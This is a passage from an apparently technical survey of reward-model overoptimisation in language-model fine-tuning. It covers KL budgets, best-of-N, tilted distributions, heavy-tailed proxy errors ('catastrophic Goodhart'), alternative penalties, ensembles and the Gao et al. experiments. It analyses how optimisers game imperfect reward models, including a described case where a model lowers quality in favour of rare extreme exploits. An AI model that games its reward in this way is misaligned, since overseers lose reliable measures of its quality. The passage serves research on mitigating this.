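|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.268 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.549 | 0.524 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.951 | 0.690 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.319 | 0.812 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.386 | 0.833 |

The first 0.144 nats double the success rate, while the last 0.067 nats before 1.386 raise it by only one percentage point. Past 1.386 nats the ceiling keeps rising, reaching an impossible gain of 2 at 8 nats. Beyond 1.386 nats, the model can move further from its base only by narrowing its choice among correct answers or by making errors again.

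The useful budget therefore depends on the difficulty of the prompt. It is 0.105 nats when the base model is right nine times in ten and 6.9 nats when it is right once in a thousand. A cap of 2 nats on every prompt would far exceed the useful budget for the easy prompts, but would limit an ideal optimiser to a success rate of about 39% on the hard ones.

The same relation holds for any pass mark. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a chosen score. If a single draw reaches that score with probability p, the procedure needs 1/p draws on average (four when p = 0.25), and its output distribution is ln(1/p) nats from the base model.

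### How far best-of-N moves

Best-of-N has no explicit penalty or budget, but its distance from the base model has a simple formula. Give each response a percentile u, the share of base responses that score lower. If scores are continuous and no two responses share one, the percentile of a random base response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below u with probability u^N, so the highest has density N u^(N−1), against a base density of 1. The log-ratio is

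ln N + (N − 1) ln u

Under best-of-N, the average of ln u is −1/N. The distance is therefore

K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For large N this is about one nat less than ln N.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound for a model with finitely many responses, although many papers used it as if it were always exact. A response with probability 0.25 occupies a quarter of the percentile scale, and best-of-N can't favour the top of that quarter over the bottom. Merging outcomes like this can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Mroueh uses this fact to extend the bound beyond finite sets of responses, and shows that the formula is exact in the continuous case. In the rice example, the formula gives 0.193 nats for best-of-2, while the true distance is 0.141.

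The formula can greatly overstate the distance. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. The true distance can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, but for N = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91. The size of the error depends on whether the base model is likely to produce the winning response more than once in N draws. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the distance by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is 0.002 nats for N = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. In a test that asked Gemma 9B, a small Google model, "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 draws.

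Published curves that use this formula for the distance of best-of-N therefore either place it correctly or make it look less efficient than it is. For right-or-wrong rewards, best-of-N with random tie-breaking lies exactly on the frontier, because it doesn't change the relative probabilities among correct answers or among wrong answers. With p = 0.25 and N = 4, it succeeds 68% of the time at a distance of 0.415 nats, while the formula gives 0.636 nats.

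### Best-of-N with normal rewards

If the base model's rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the distance formula is exact and the gain is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The last column gives the KL divergence of best-of-N from the tilted distribution at the same distance from the base.

| N | Distance K (nats) | Expected maximum | Ceiling √(2K) | KL from the tilted distribution (nats) |
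|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.67 |

Best-of-N reaches 91% of the ceiling with four draws and 94% with a thousand, but 250 times as many draws bring only about three times the gain. The tilted distribution with the same average reward as best-of-N has a penalty of σ divided by the expected maximum of the draws, measured in standard deviations. This penalty is 0.97σ for four draws and 0.31σ for a thousand. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a similar conversion under assumptions it describes as strong.

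The last column uses the lemma by Yang and colleagues that limits this divergence to ε/λ, where ε is the shortfall in average reward from the best at budget K. The free-energy identity proves it in one step:

KL(π ‖ π_λ) = KL(π ‖ π0) − K + ε/λ

If π stays within the budget, the first two terms add up to zero or less, so the divergence is at most ε/λ. If π uses the whole budget, as it does here, the divergence is exactly ε/λ. For N = 1,000, the shortfall ε is 0.196 and λ is 0.291, so the divergence is 0.67 nats.

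The two distributions can grow further apart even when the shortfall in reward is small. The score of the best of a thousand draws has a standard deviation of about 0.35, while scores under the tilted distribution keep a standard deviation of 1. At a million draws, the divergence between the two distributions is about one nat.

When one response in 16 meets the pass mark, rewind-and-repeat needs 16 draws on average, as many as best-of-16, and its average reward is higher, at 1.97 against 1.77. But it moves 2.77 nats from the base, where the ceiling on average reward is 2.35, so it is only 84% efficient. Beirami and colleagues likewise find that best-of-N gives a better tradeoff between reward and KL divergence, and that rewind-and-repeat gets more reward from the same computation.

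### When best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution

Yang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between best-of-N with N = exp(K) and the tilted distribution with budget K, divided by the number of symbols m in the response, tends to zero as m grows. The budget is δ nats per symbol, so K = mδ and N = exp(mδ). They assume that the model is memoryless, meaning it draws each symbol independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is additive, meaning it is the sum of a fixed score for each symbol.

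The probability that a long response of m symbols from the base model has a given set of symbol proportions is roughly exp(−md), where d is the KL divergence of those proportions from the model's symbol probabilities. Among exp(mδ) draws, we can therefore expect to find any proportions with d below δ, and essentially none with d above it. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring proportions among the draws, which amounts to maximising reward within δ nats per symbol. The tilted distribution over symbols solves the same problem, so the two methods earn the same reward per symbol in the limit. The lemma then implies that they are also close per symbol.

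The running example in Yang and colleagues' paper has three symbols with base probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Their rewards are the logarithms of 2/3, 1/9 and 2/9, so the first symbol has the highest reward. With δ = 0.11, the tilted probabilities are about 0.39, 0.16 and 0.45. For responses of ten symbols, the budget is 1.1 nats, and exp(1.1) is about 3. Yang and colleagues call the average proportions under best-of-3 "remarkably close" to the tilted ones, but best-of-3 moves at most ln 3 − 2/3 = 0.43 nats from the base, which is too little to reach them. A normal approximation puts its average proportions near 0.29, 0.21 and 0.50, with a little over half of the possible gain. Seven draws, which use up to 1.09 nats, would achieve about nine-tenths of that gain.

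Taking N = exp(K) therefore leaves almost a whole nat of the budget unused. At 0.11 nats per token, a 200-token response has a budget of 22 nats, so the unused nat hardly matters, but best-of-N would need 3.6 billion draws. With a few thousand draws, which may be the most that is practical, the unused nat is a noticeable part of the budget.

The result also concerns the divergence per symbol, so the total divergence can keep growing slowly, as it does for normal rewards in the table. Real language models choose each token based on earlier ones, which violates the assumption of independent tokens, and the correctness of a proof isn't a sum of scores for its words. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* relaxes the independence assumption and derives the limiting divergence per symbol for models with memory.

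For a finite number of draws, Mroueh bounds the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution when all rewards lie between −M and M. The bound contains the factor exp(2M/λ), which makes it very weak for small λ. Suppose the base model scores +1 or −1 with equal probability and λ = 0.5. Mroueh's bound is about 199 nats. The lemma by Yang and colleagues gives a bound of 1.9 nats for any model that stays within the budget and scores no worse than the base.

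The shape of the upper tail better indicates how close best-of-N and the tilted distribution are. If the reward is the logarithm of the percentile u, tilting multiplies the base density by u^(1/λ). With λ = 1/(N − 1), this gives exactly the best-of-N distribution for every N. If rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, best-of-4 uses 0.636 nats, and the tilted distribution with the same average reward uses 0.617. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, reduce the gap for such rewards to at most 0.007 nats by drawing the number of samples at random, as one plus a Poisson variable. Replacing scores with percentiles makes many reward distributions uniform, but it also changes the reward and therefore the optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) keeps the original reward and picks one of the N responses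 at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ). The result approaches the tilted distribution for that λ as N grows.

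## What the theory predicts when the reward is wrong

The frontier and its ceilings hold for any reward, including one that measures the wrong thing. Each response has a proxy reward r and a gold reward g, and we can track the average of g as the model moves along the frontier for r.

### Where gold reward peaks

With b = 1/λ, the average gold reward under the tilted distribution is Σ π0(y) g(y) exp(b r(y)) / Z. Differentiating with respect to b gives

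rate of change = average of (g × r) − (average of g) × (average of r)

where every average is over the current tilted distribution. The right side is the covariance of gold and proxy reward, an identity that Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, also states. Gold reward therefore rises as long as higher proxy scores go with higher gold scores among the current model's responses. It peaks where the covariance reaches zero, and falls once the covariance is negative.

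Since K grows at the rate bV, where V is the variance of the proxy reward, dividing the two rates gives the gold reward gained per nat:

λ × covariance(g, r) / V

The ratio of covariance to variance is the slope of the best straight line for predicting gold reward from proxy reward. If the slope is one half, a nat that adds λ points of proxy reward adds only λ/2 points of gold reward. A developer who wants at least λ* points of gold reward per nat should set the penalty to λ* divided by the slope, or 2λ* in this case.

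In the rice example, users value only answer B, so the average gold reward is the probability of B. The covariance is that probability times (1 − average proxy reward), so it reaches zero when the average proxy reward is 1. This happens at λ = 2.89, only 0.044 nats from the base model, where the gold reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.261. Best-of-2 has a gold reward of 0.31, higher than any tilted distribution reaches. Tilting is the best way to raise the proxy reward for a given KL divergence, but another method may do better on the gold reward.

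The base model's responses determine where an ideal optimiser's gold reward peaks. Tilting preserves the relative probabilities of responses with equal proxy scores, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) also proves. It therefore leaves the average gold reward at each proxy score unchanged and only shifts probability from lower scores to higher ones. Gold reward can fall only if the base model's highest-scoring responses are worse, on average, than some that score lower. A real training run has no such restriction, because it can also change the mix of responses at a given score.

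### Noise alone gives no stopping point

Suppose gold and proxy rewards are jointly normal over the base model's responses, with standard deviations σ and σ_r and correlation ρ. Tilting moves the two averages but leaves the variances and the covariance unchanged. The covariance is ρσσ_r at every λ, so the gold gain is ρσσ_r/λ. Since K = σ_r²/(2λ²), this becomes

gold gain = ρσ√(2K)

The gold gain is a fixed fraction ρ of the gain from a perfect reward with the same budget, and it never falls as the budget grows. With ρ = 0.7 and σ = 1, it is 1.4 at 2 nats and 2.8 at 8 nats, compared with 2 and 4 for a perfect reward. Reaching the same gold reward with the proxy takes 1/ρ² times as many nats, which is about twice as many here.

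The result doesn't require normal distributions. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus an independent error n, with any distribution for which Z is finite. The factor exp(br) then splits into exp(bg) × exp(bn), so tilting acts on the gold reward and the error separately, and they stay independent. The covariance of g and r is therefore the variance of g, which can't be negative. At a given λ, the gold reward is the same as with a perfect reward model, and the error only adds to the distance from the base. If the gold reward and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, then at λ = 0.5 the gold gain is 2 with or without the error, but the error puts the model 4 nats from the base instead of 2.

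Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion for normally distributed gold reward with independent noise that is either normal or bounded. Under these assumptions, optimisation raises gold reward and noise in proportion to their variances, so gold reward always rises with proxy reward. In their experiments, gold reward eventually fell, so noise of this kind could not fully explain the results.

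In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the related result that gold reward grows without limit as λ goes to zero if the error is independent and light-tailed and the gold reward has no upper limit. Their definition of a light tail includes exponential tails, for which the result isn't quite right. If the error follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the tilted distribution exists only for λ above 1. With a normal gold reward of standard deviation 1, the gold gain is 1/λ, so it never reaches 1. Going from 2.7 to 7.1 nats raises the proxy gain from 4.8 to 9.9 but the gold gain only from 0.8 to 0.9. Nearly all the extra distance goes into selecting for error, although gold reward doesn't fall.

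### Errors that grow away from the base model

A peak requires an error that depends on the quality of the response. For example, let z be an answer's length in standard deviations above the base model's average. Suppose the reward model scores each answer z, but its true value to users is z − z²/4. The two nearly agree around the average length, but as answers get longer, added length helps users less, and beyond z = 2 it makes answers worse.

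If z is normally distributed, tilting moves its average to 1/λ, at a distance of K = 1/(2λ²). The gold gain is then

√(2K) − K/2

| K (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Covariance of gold and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 12.5 | 5 | −1.25 | −1.5 |

The best budget is 2 nats. One of the curves Gao and colleagues fitted to their experiments is also a square root minus a linear term.

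Over the base model's responses, the correlation between the two rewards in this example is 0.94. If the rewards were jointly normal with the same variances and correlation, the gold gain would equal the proxy gain at every budget and never peak. So a developer can't tell from the correlation on base responses alone where to stop, or whether there is a best place to stop, because that depends on how the gold reward behaves at high proxy scores. Here, about 2.3% of base responses lie beyond the turning point at z = 2, enough to notice in a sample of a thousand. If the gold reward were z − z²/8, the turning point would be at z = 4 and the best budget would be 8 nats. Only about one base response in 30,000 would lie beyond that point, so a developer would need a very large sample to see the gold reward turn down.

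Proxy error can limit gold reward even when it isn't biased against good responses. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1, which get unbiased normal noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 if the stated 4 is a variance. Strong optimisation selects responses in this band that have large positive noise. As λ falls, the average gold reward rises to 0.46 near λ = 1.2, slips to 0.43 near λ = 0.7, and then climbs slowly towards 1. The paper gives a limit of zero for a related method that selects responses above an ever higher threshold, but the limit there is also 1, the top of the noisy band. The example still shows that thin tails and zero average error don't guarantee unlimited gains. It also shows that the covariance can cross zero more than once, so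 the first peak in gold reward isn't always the highest.

### What general bounds can and cannot predict

Mroueh derives a general inequality for how much of the proxy gain carries over to the gold reward. Call the amount by which the proxy overestimates a response, minus the base model's average overestimate, its excess. Comparing the free energies of the two rewards gives

gold gain ≤ proxy gain − λ ln( average of exp(excess/λ) )

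where the average is over π_gold, the distribution tilted by the gold reward. Mroueh then assumes that the subtracted term is at least δ × KL(π_gold ‖ π0) for some positive δ. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian, the gold gain is at most

σ√(2K) − δ KL(π_gold ‖ π0)

The bound has the shape of a square root minus a penalty, and Mroueh says that it explains the observed fall in gold reward. But the bound assumes the growth in overestimation, and it is only an upper limit, so it can keep rising while the gold reward falls. The penalty also uses the distance from the base of a model trained on the gold reward, and this may be much smaller than the distance of the model being studied. In the length example at 8 nats, the true gold gain is back to zero, but even the first inequality, which doesn't use the extra assumption, allows a gain of up to 2.78.

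Mroueh gives a simpler result for best-of-N when the proxy is never wrong by more than ε. Changing the distribution of responses can then change the average error by at most 2ε, so the gold gain stays within 2ε of the proxy gain, and a proxy gain above 2ε guarantees some gold gain. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that in many realistic cases the proxy's error has no upper limit.

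Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare a model tilted by the proxy reward with one tilted by the gold reward at the same penalty λ. The proxy-tilted model weights each response by an extra factor of exp(error/λ). If the proxy overrates a response by one point, the factor is 2.7 at λ = 1 and 55 at λ = 0.25. They conclude that the effect of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as λ falls.

The loss of gold reward may not grow exponentially, even though the weights on individual errors do. If the proxy's error is independent noise, the model tilted by the proxy reward r has the same average gold reward at every λ as the model tilted by the gold reward g, so the loss is zero. Close to the base model, average gold reward rises by 1/λ times the variance of g for the gold-tilted model and by 1/λ times the covariance of g and r for the proxy-tilted one, so the loss grows only in proportion to 1/λ.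 *Steered Not Stirred* bounds the loss near the base model using the proxy's mean squared error on base responses.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a bound that holds at any λ. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the loss is at most

( exp(2B/λ) / λ ) × (standard deviation of g) × (root-mean-square error)

with the last two measured on the base model. Suppose B = 1, the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the root-mean-square error is 0.1. The bound is 0.14 at λ = 2 and 0.74 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5 it is about 11, although no loss can exceed 2. The bound is useful only for a model that stays close to its base.

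An exact formula shows why the error on base responses is such a poor guide. In a paper on steering image and molecule generators, Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, calculate the divergence between the proxy-tilted and gold-tilted distributions. Blend the two rewards as (1 − s)g + sr, so that s = 0 gives the gold reward and s = 1 the proxy, and let D(s) be the variance of the error r − g under the distribution tilted by that blend. Then

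KL(π_proxy ‖ π_gold) = (1/λ²) × ∫ s D(s) ds, for s from 0 to 1

The factor s gives the most weight to distributions near the proxy-tilted one, so the integral depends most on how much the error varies among responses like those the optimiser ends up choosing. If the rewards are jointly normal, tilting leaves the error's variance unchanged and the integral is half that variance. In the length example, however, the error's variance rises from 0.125 on base responses to 1.125 under the proxy-tilted model at 2 nats.

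By the free-energy identity, λ times this divergence equals the gold free energy that the developer gives up by optimising the proxy instead of the gold reward. Calculating the divergence requires gold scores for responses from the optimised model, which the developer lacks before training.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If very high proxy scores are common enough, even a tiny KL budget allows an enormous proxy gain, as the earlier example of a very heavy tail showed. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a high score falls more slowly than any exponential. They show that the gold reward may then hardly improve. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

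The construction again moves a small share of the model's output to responses that score very high, here above a threshold t. Within the groups above and below t, relative probabilities stay the same. For instance, suppose the base model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, and the new model's do so with probability 1/t^0.8. The last column uses the ceiling σ√(2K) for a sub-Gaussian gold reward with σ = 1.

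| Threshold t | Share above t | Proxy gain | K (nats) | Highest possible gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 24 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

The proxy gain keeps growing while the distance and the possible gold gain shrink towards zero. In the last row, about one response in 63,000 accounts for the whole proxy gain, so a user would see practically the same model as before.

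The result requires a heavy-tailed proxy reward and a light-tailed gold reward, but the error needn't be independent of the gold reward. It holds for language models as well as for distributions of scores, because suitable probabilities for each token can reproduce any reweighting of whole responses.

However, the construction shows only that such models exist, not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the free energy has no maximum at any λ, so the theory no longer picks out one best model, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed cap on KL is likely to lead to a bad outcome. They consider a model that can vary the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits score very highly, lowering quality reduces the proxy reward much less than exploiting less often does,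 so the optimiser lowers quality first.

A simpler optimiser keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward of the kept responses returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold selects better responses at first, but eventually it selects only large errors. Even independent error can therefore produce a best stopping point.

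Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated texts were roughly normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

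Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that a model producing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Selecting Llama's better responses would raise average reward far more at the same distance.

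This evidence suggests that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a problem for these two reward models. But the evidence is about the tails of the reward rather than those of the error, and failing to find extreme scores doesn't rule them out. Both models are also small and old by current standards. Because the tails looked light, Kwa and colleagues attribute the overoptimization Gao and colleagues observed mainly to dependence between the error and the gold reward.

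### Bounding the reward

The simplest protection against a heavy tail is to limit the score any one response can get. The square-root ceiling then applies, so a tiny move away from the base distribution can't produce a huge gain in the proxy reward.

The limit on reward has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average reward instead makes the problem worse. Once the average is high, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the optimiser gains more by reducing KL and ends up with rare, extreme exploits.

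Clipping scores can also introduce errors. If a trading system's reward stops rising at some profit, the system gets the same reward for a large gain above that point as for an enormous one. A bounded reward also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization, as the rice example shows.

### Measuring distance differently

Laidlaw and colleagues propose measuring distance with chi-squared divergence instead of KL. Chi-squared divergence is the average of π(y)/π0(y) over the trained model's responses, minus 1, while KL is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. A response that training makes a thousand times more probable counts as 6.9 in the KL average but 1,000 in the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed example with t = 10,000, KL is 0.012 nats, while chi-squared is about 400,000.

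They prove a lower bound on gold reward that depends only on the correlation ρ between the two rewards on the base model's output. Measure both rewards from their base averages in standard deviations, and write the proxy as ρg + √(1 − ρ²) × e, where e has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with g under the base model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, training can raise the average of e by at most the square root of chi-squared. Subtracting this worst case gives

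gold gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared) ) / ρ

This lower limit can guarantee that gold reward has improved, which an upper limit cannot do. It also suggests maximising the proxy reward minus σ_r√(1 − ρ²) times the square root of chi-squared. A developer can estimate ρ by collecting gold scores, such as careful human ratings, for a sample of responses from the base model.

The guarantee is conservative because it has to cover every gold reward with that correlation. In the length example, it is strongest at about 0.8 nats and ends at about 1.7. Gold reward actually peaks at 2 nats and stays above the base model's until 8. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term reward hacking only for models whose gold reward is below the base model's, so a model between 2 and 8 nats is overoptimized but doesn't meet their definition of reward hacking.

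One test of the idea used a language model, with a larger reward model as the gold reward and the best penalty strength for each method. The base model's median gold reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. It was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the five KL runs, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the chi-squared penalty gives a higher gold reward. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

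For a model that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations the trained and base models reach, as well as their choices in each one. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a single response to a prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bases an optimisation problem on the same kind of correlation between proxy and true reward.

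KL and chi-squared both belong to a family called f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the probability ratio over the base model's responses. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the best model for many of these penalties. It multiplies each base probability by

h( (r(y) − constant)/λ )

where h is the inverse of the derivative of f. For KL, h is exponential, which gives the tilted distribution. For the sum of KL and chi-squared, h eventually grows only in a straight line. With λ = 1, overrating a rare response by ten points multiplies its weight by 22,000 under a KL penalty. Under the mixed penalty, the same error adds at most 5 to the weight. Wu and colleagues prove that methods using such penalties can learn efficiently from new comparisons, but their guarantees don't show which divergence preserves the most gold reward.

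A penalty that discourages rare errors also discourages rare successes. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a model that always solves it must have a KL divergence from the base model of at least 6.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of at least 999. If the base model solves the problem a quarter of the time, these minimums fall to 1.4 nats and 3. A chi-squared penalty therefore restricts learning most on hard problems, which makes little sense if the reward reliably checks the answer.

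### Averaging several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and optimise their average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gold reward of the resulting tilted model approaches that of the gold-tilted model at a rate of n^(−1/2), where n is the number of reward models. Averaging n independent errors divides their root-mean-square size by √n, and the general bound on the loss is proportional to that size. Quadrupling the number of reward models therefore halves the bound, but the factor exp(2B/λ)/λ can still make it too large to be useful.

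The theorem assumes that the reward models' errors are independent and that the models' expected score for every response equals the gold reward. The second assumption excludes the kind of error that produces a peak in the length example. If every reward model learned from annotators who favour long answers, averaging the models does not remove that preference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave this kind of systematic bias to future work.

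In the length example, however, averaging reward models can lower the gold reward if the KL budget is large. Suppose each reward model scores an answer as z plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. With one reward model, gold reward peaks at 4 nats, since half of the distance goes into selecting for noise. With the average of four, it peaks at 2.5 nats, and with the average of very many, at 2 nats. The peak gold gain is 1 in every case. At a budget of 1 nat, switching from one reward model to a very large ensemble raises the gold gain from 0.75 to 0.91. At 4 nats, the switch lowers the gain from 1 to 0.83, because the less noisy proxy moves answers further past the best length. A developer who adopts an ensemble may therefore need a smaller KL budget than before.

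Some shared errors come from which responses the annotators compare. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider comparisons that fall into two separate groups, such as when helpful answers are compared only with each other and refusals only with each other. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding a point to every answer and subtracting one from every refusal fits the data equally well. At λ = 0.5, this shift multiplies the odds of answering over refusing by exp(4), or about 55. If the base model answers half the time and both kinds of response are equally good, the tilted model answers 98% of the time, which moves it 0.6 nats from the base model with no gain in gold reward.

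An ensemble corrects such a shift only if the shift varies randomly around zero across reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest asking annotators which response is better and by how much. In this example, having annotators compare some answers directly with refusals would also help.

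## Experiments with a simulated true reward

The point at which gold reward peaks depends on how good the responses with the highest proxy scores really are, which the theory can't predict. Measuring it takes gold scores for a very large number of responses, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of people, and its scores defined what counted as good. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then tracked the large model's score while optimising against a small one. Many later experiments on overoptimization use the same design.

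### The original experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The base models were GPT-3-series models fine-tuned on human-written example answers, and most runs used one with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of responses, used the gold model to label the higher-scoring one in each pair, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They shifted and rescaled the scores so that the base model's average gold reward is zero and a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above that average.

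The experiments used best-of-N and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. The distance for best-of-N was calculated from the usual formula, ln N − (N − 1)/N. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

With both methods, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. Two simple curves describe the gold reward in terms of d = √K, the square root of the distance from the base model in nats:

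best-of-N: gold gain = d(a − b d)

PPO: gold gain = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues found both forms by trying candidates on their data. They chose the best-of-N form after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and before running N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve predicted the new results well. Their test of the PPO form was less strict because they had already seen the later data when they chose it. They fitted the curve to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest.

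### Where the curves peak

The best-of-N curve has slope a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). The gold gain there is a²/(4b). The PPO curve has slope a − b ln d − b, so its peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gold gain at the peak is b times that d.

The table uses made-up coefficients, chosen only to illustrate the shapes.

| K (nats) | d | Best-of-N, a = 1, b = 0.25 | PPO, a = 0.6, b = 0.2 |
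|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.39 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.39 |
| 403 | 20.1 | – | 0 |

On the best-of-N curve, the gain falls to zero at four times the best budget. On the PPO curve, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times the best budget, whatever the coefficients. The best-of-N column stops at 16 nats because going further would take more than 24 million draws.

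The best PPO budget is very sensitive to the coefficients because they appear in an exponent. If b were 0.18 instead of 0.2, the peak would move from 55 nats to 106. For best-of-N, the same 10% cut in b raises the best budget by only 23%. But the PPO curve is so flat near its peak that a developer who stopped at 55 nats when the peak was at 106 would lose only about 4% of the possible gold gain. An experiment like this may therefore give an inaccurate estimate of the best budget and still lead to a good choice.

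### Which parts the theory explains

For jointly normal rewards, the theory gives a gold gain of ρσ√(2K), where ρ is the correlation between gold and proxy reward and σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. The first term of the best-of-N curve, a × d, has this form with a = √2 × ρσ. Since σ is 1 here, a = 1 would mean a correlation of about 0.71. The second term, −b × K, appears in the theory when the proxy's error grows with the square of the proxy score. In the earlier length example, where extra length eventually makes answers worse, the gold gain is √(2K) − K/2, the best-of-N curve with a = √2 and b = 1/2.

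The match isn't limited to that example. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, expand the gold gain of the tilted distribution near the base model and get

gold gain ≈ A√K + BK

for any well-behaved pair of rewards. Write Z for the proxy reward in standard deviations from its base average, and G for the gold reward minus its base average. Then A is √2 times the average of G × Z, and

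B = average of (G × Z²) − (2/3) × average of (G × Z) × average of Z³

with all averages over the base model's responses. B is negative if responses with extreme proxy scores tend to be worse than the straight-line trend suggests. The length example gives A = √2 and B = −1/2, as it should. For jointly normal rewards B is zero, which fits the earlier result that noise alone produces no peak.

The expansion guarantees this shape only for small distances, and only for the tilted distribution, not for best-of-N. It doesn't explain why a two-term curve should still fit at 10 nats.

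Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients in much the same way. They attribute the shortfall in a mainly to noise in the proxy, and b mostly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. They couldn't find a satisfactory curve for the proxy reward itself. Under best-of-N, it was nearly proportional to d but bent slightly downwards. If the scores were exactly normal, it would bend slightly upwards, averaging 1.29 standard deviations per unit of d with four draws and 1.33 with a thousand. The downward bend suggests that the proxy scores had a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution.

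The logarithm in the PPO curve doesn't follow from any of these formulas. The curve must also be wrong near the base model. Its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, but no method can gain more than about √2 × σ × d there. With the made-up coefficients, the curve exceeds this limit only below 0.0003 nats, so the flaw hardly matters for a single training run. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which has a finite slope at zero, but that curve extrapolated much worse. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d. The best fits had a small power, which makes the curve look almost logarithmic.

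### Reward model size and data

Larger proxies gave higher gold reward. The best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, the same value of the coefficient *a* fit every proxy, and only *b* changed, falling as the proxies grew. These trends made it possible to predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting more data helped more than repeating it. After four passes through 2,000 comparisons, a reward model had a test loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 that comes from guessing, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons brought the loss down to 0.655. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues say that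 this contradicts some of their other internal results. The coefficients showed no clean trend as the amount of data changed, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the experiment didn't produce an explicit law for the effect of data.

### The same distance means different things for different methods

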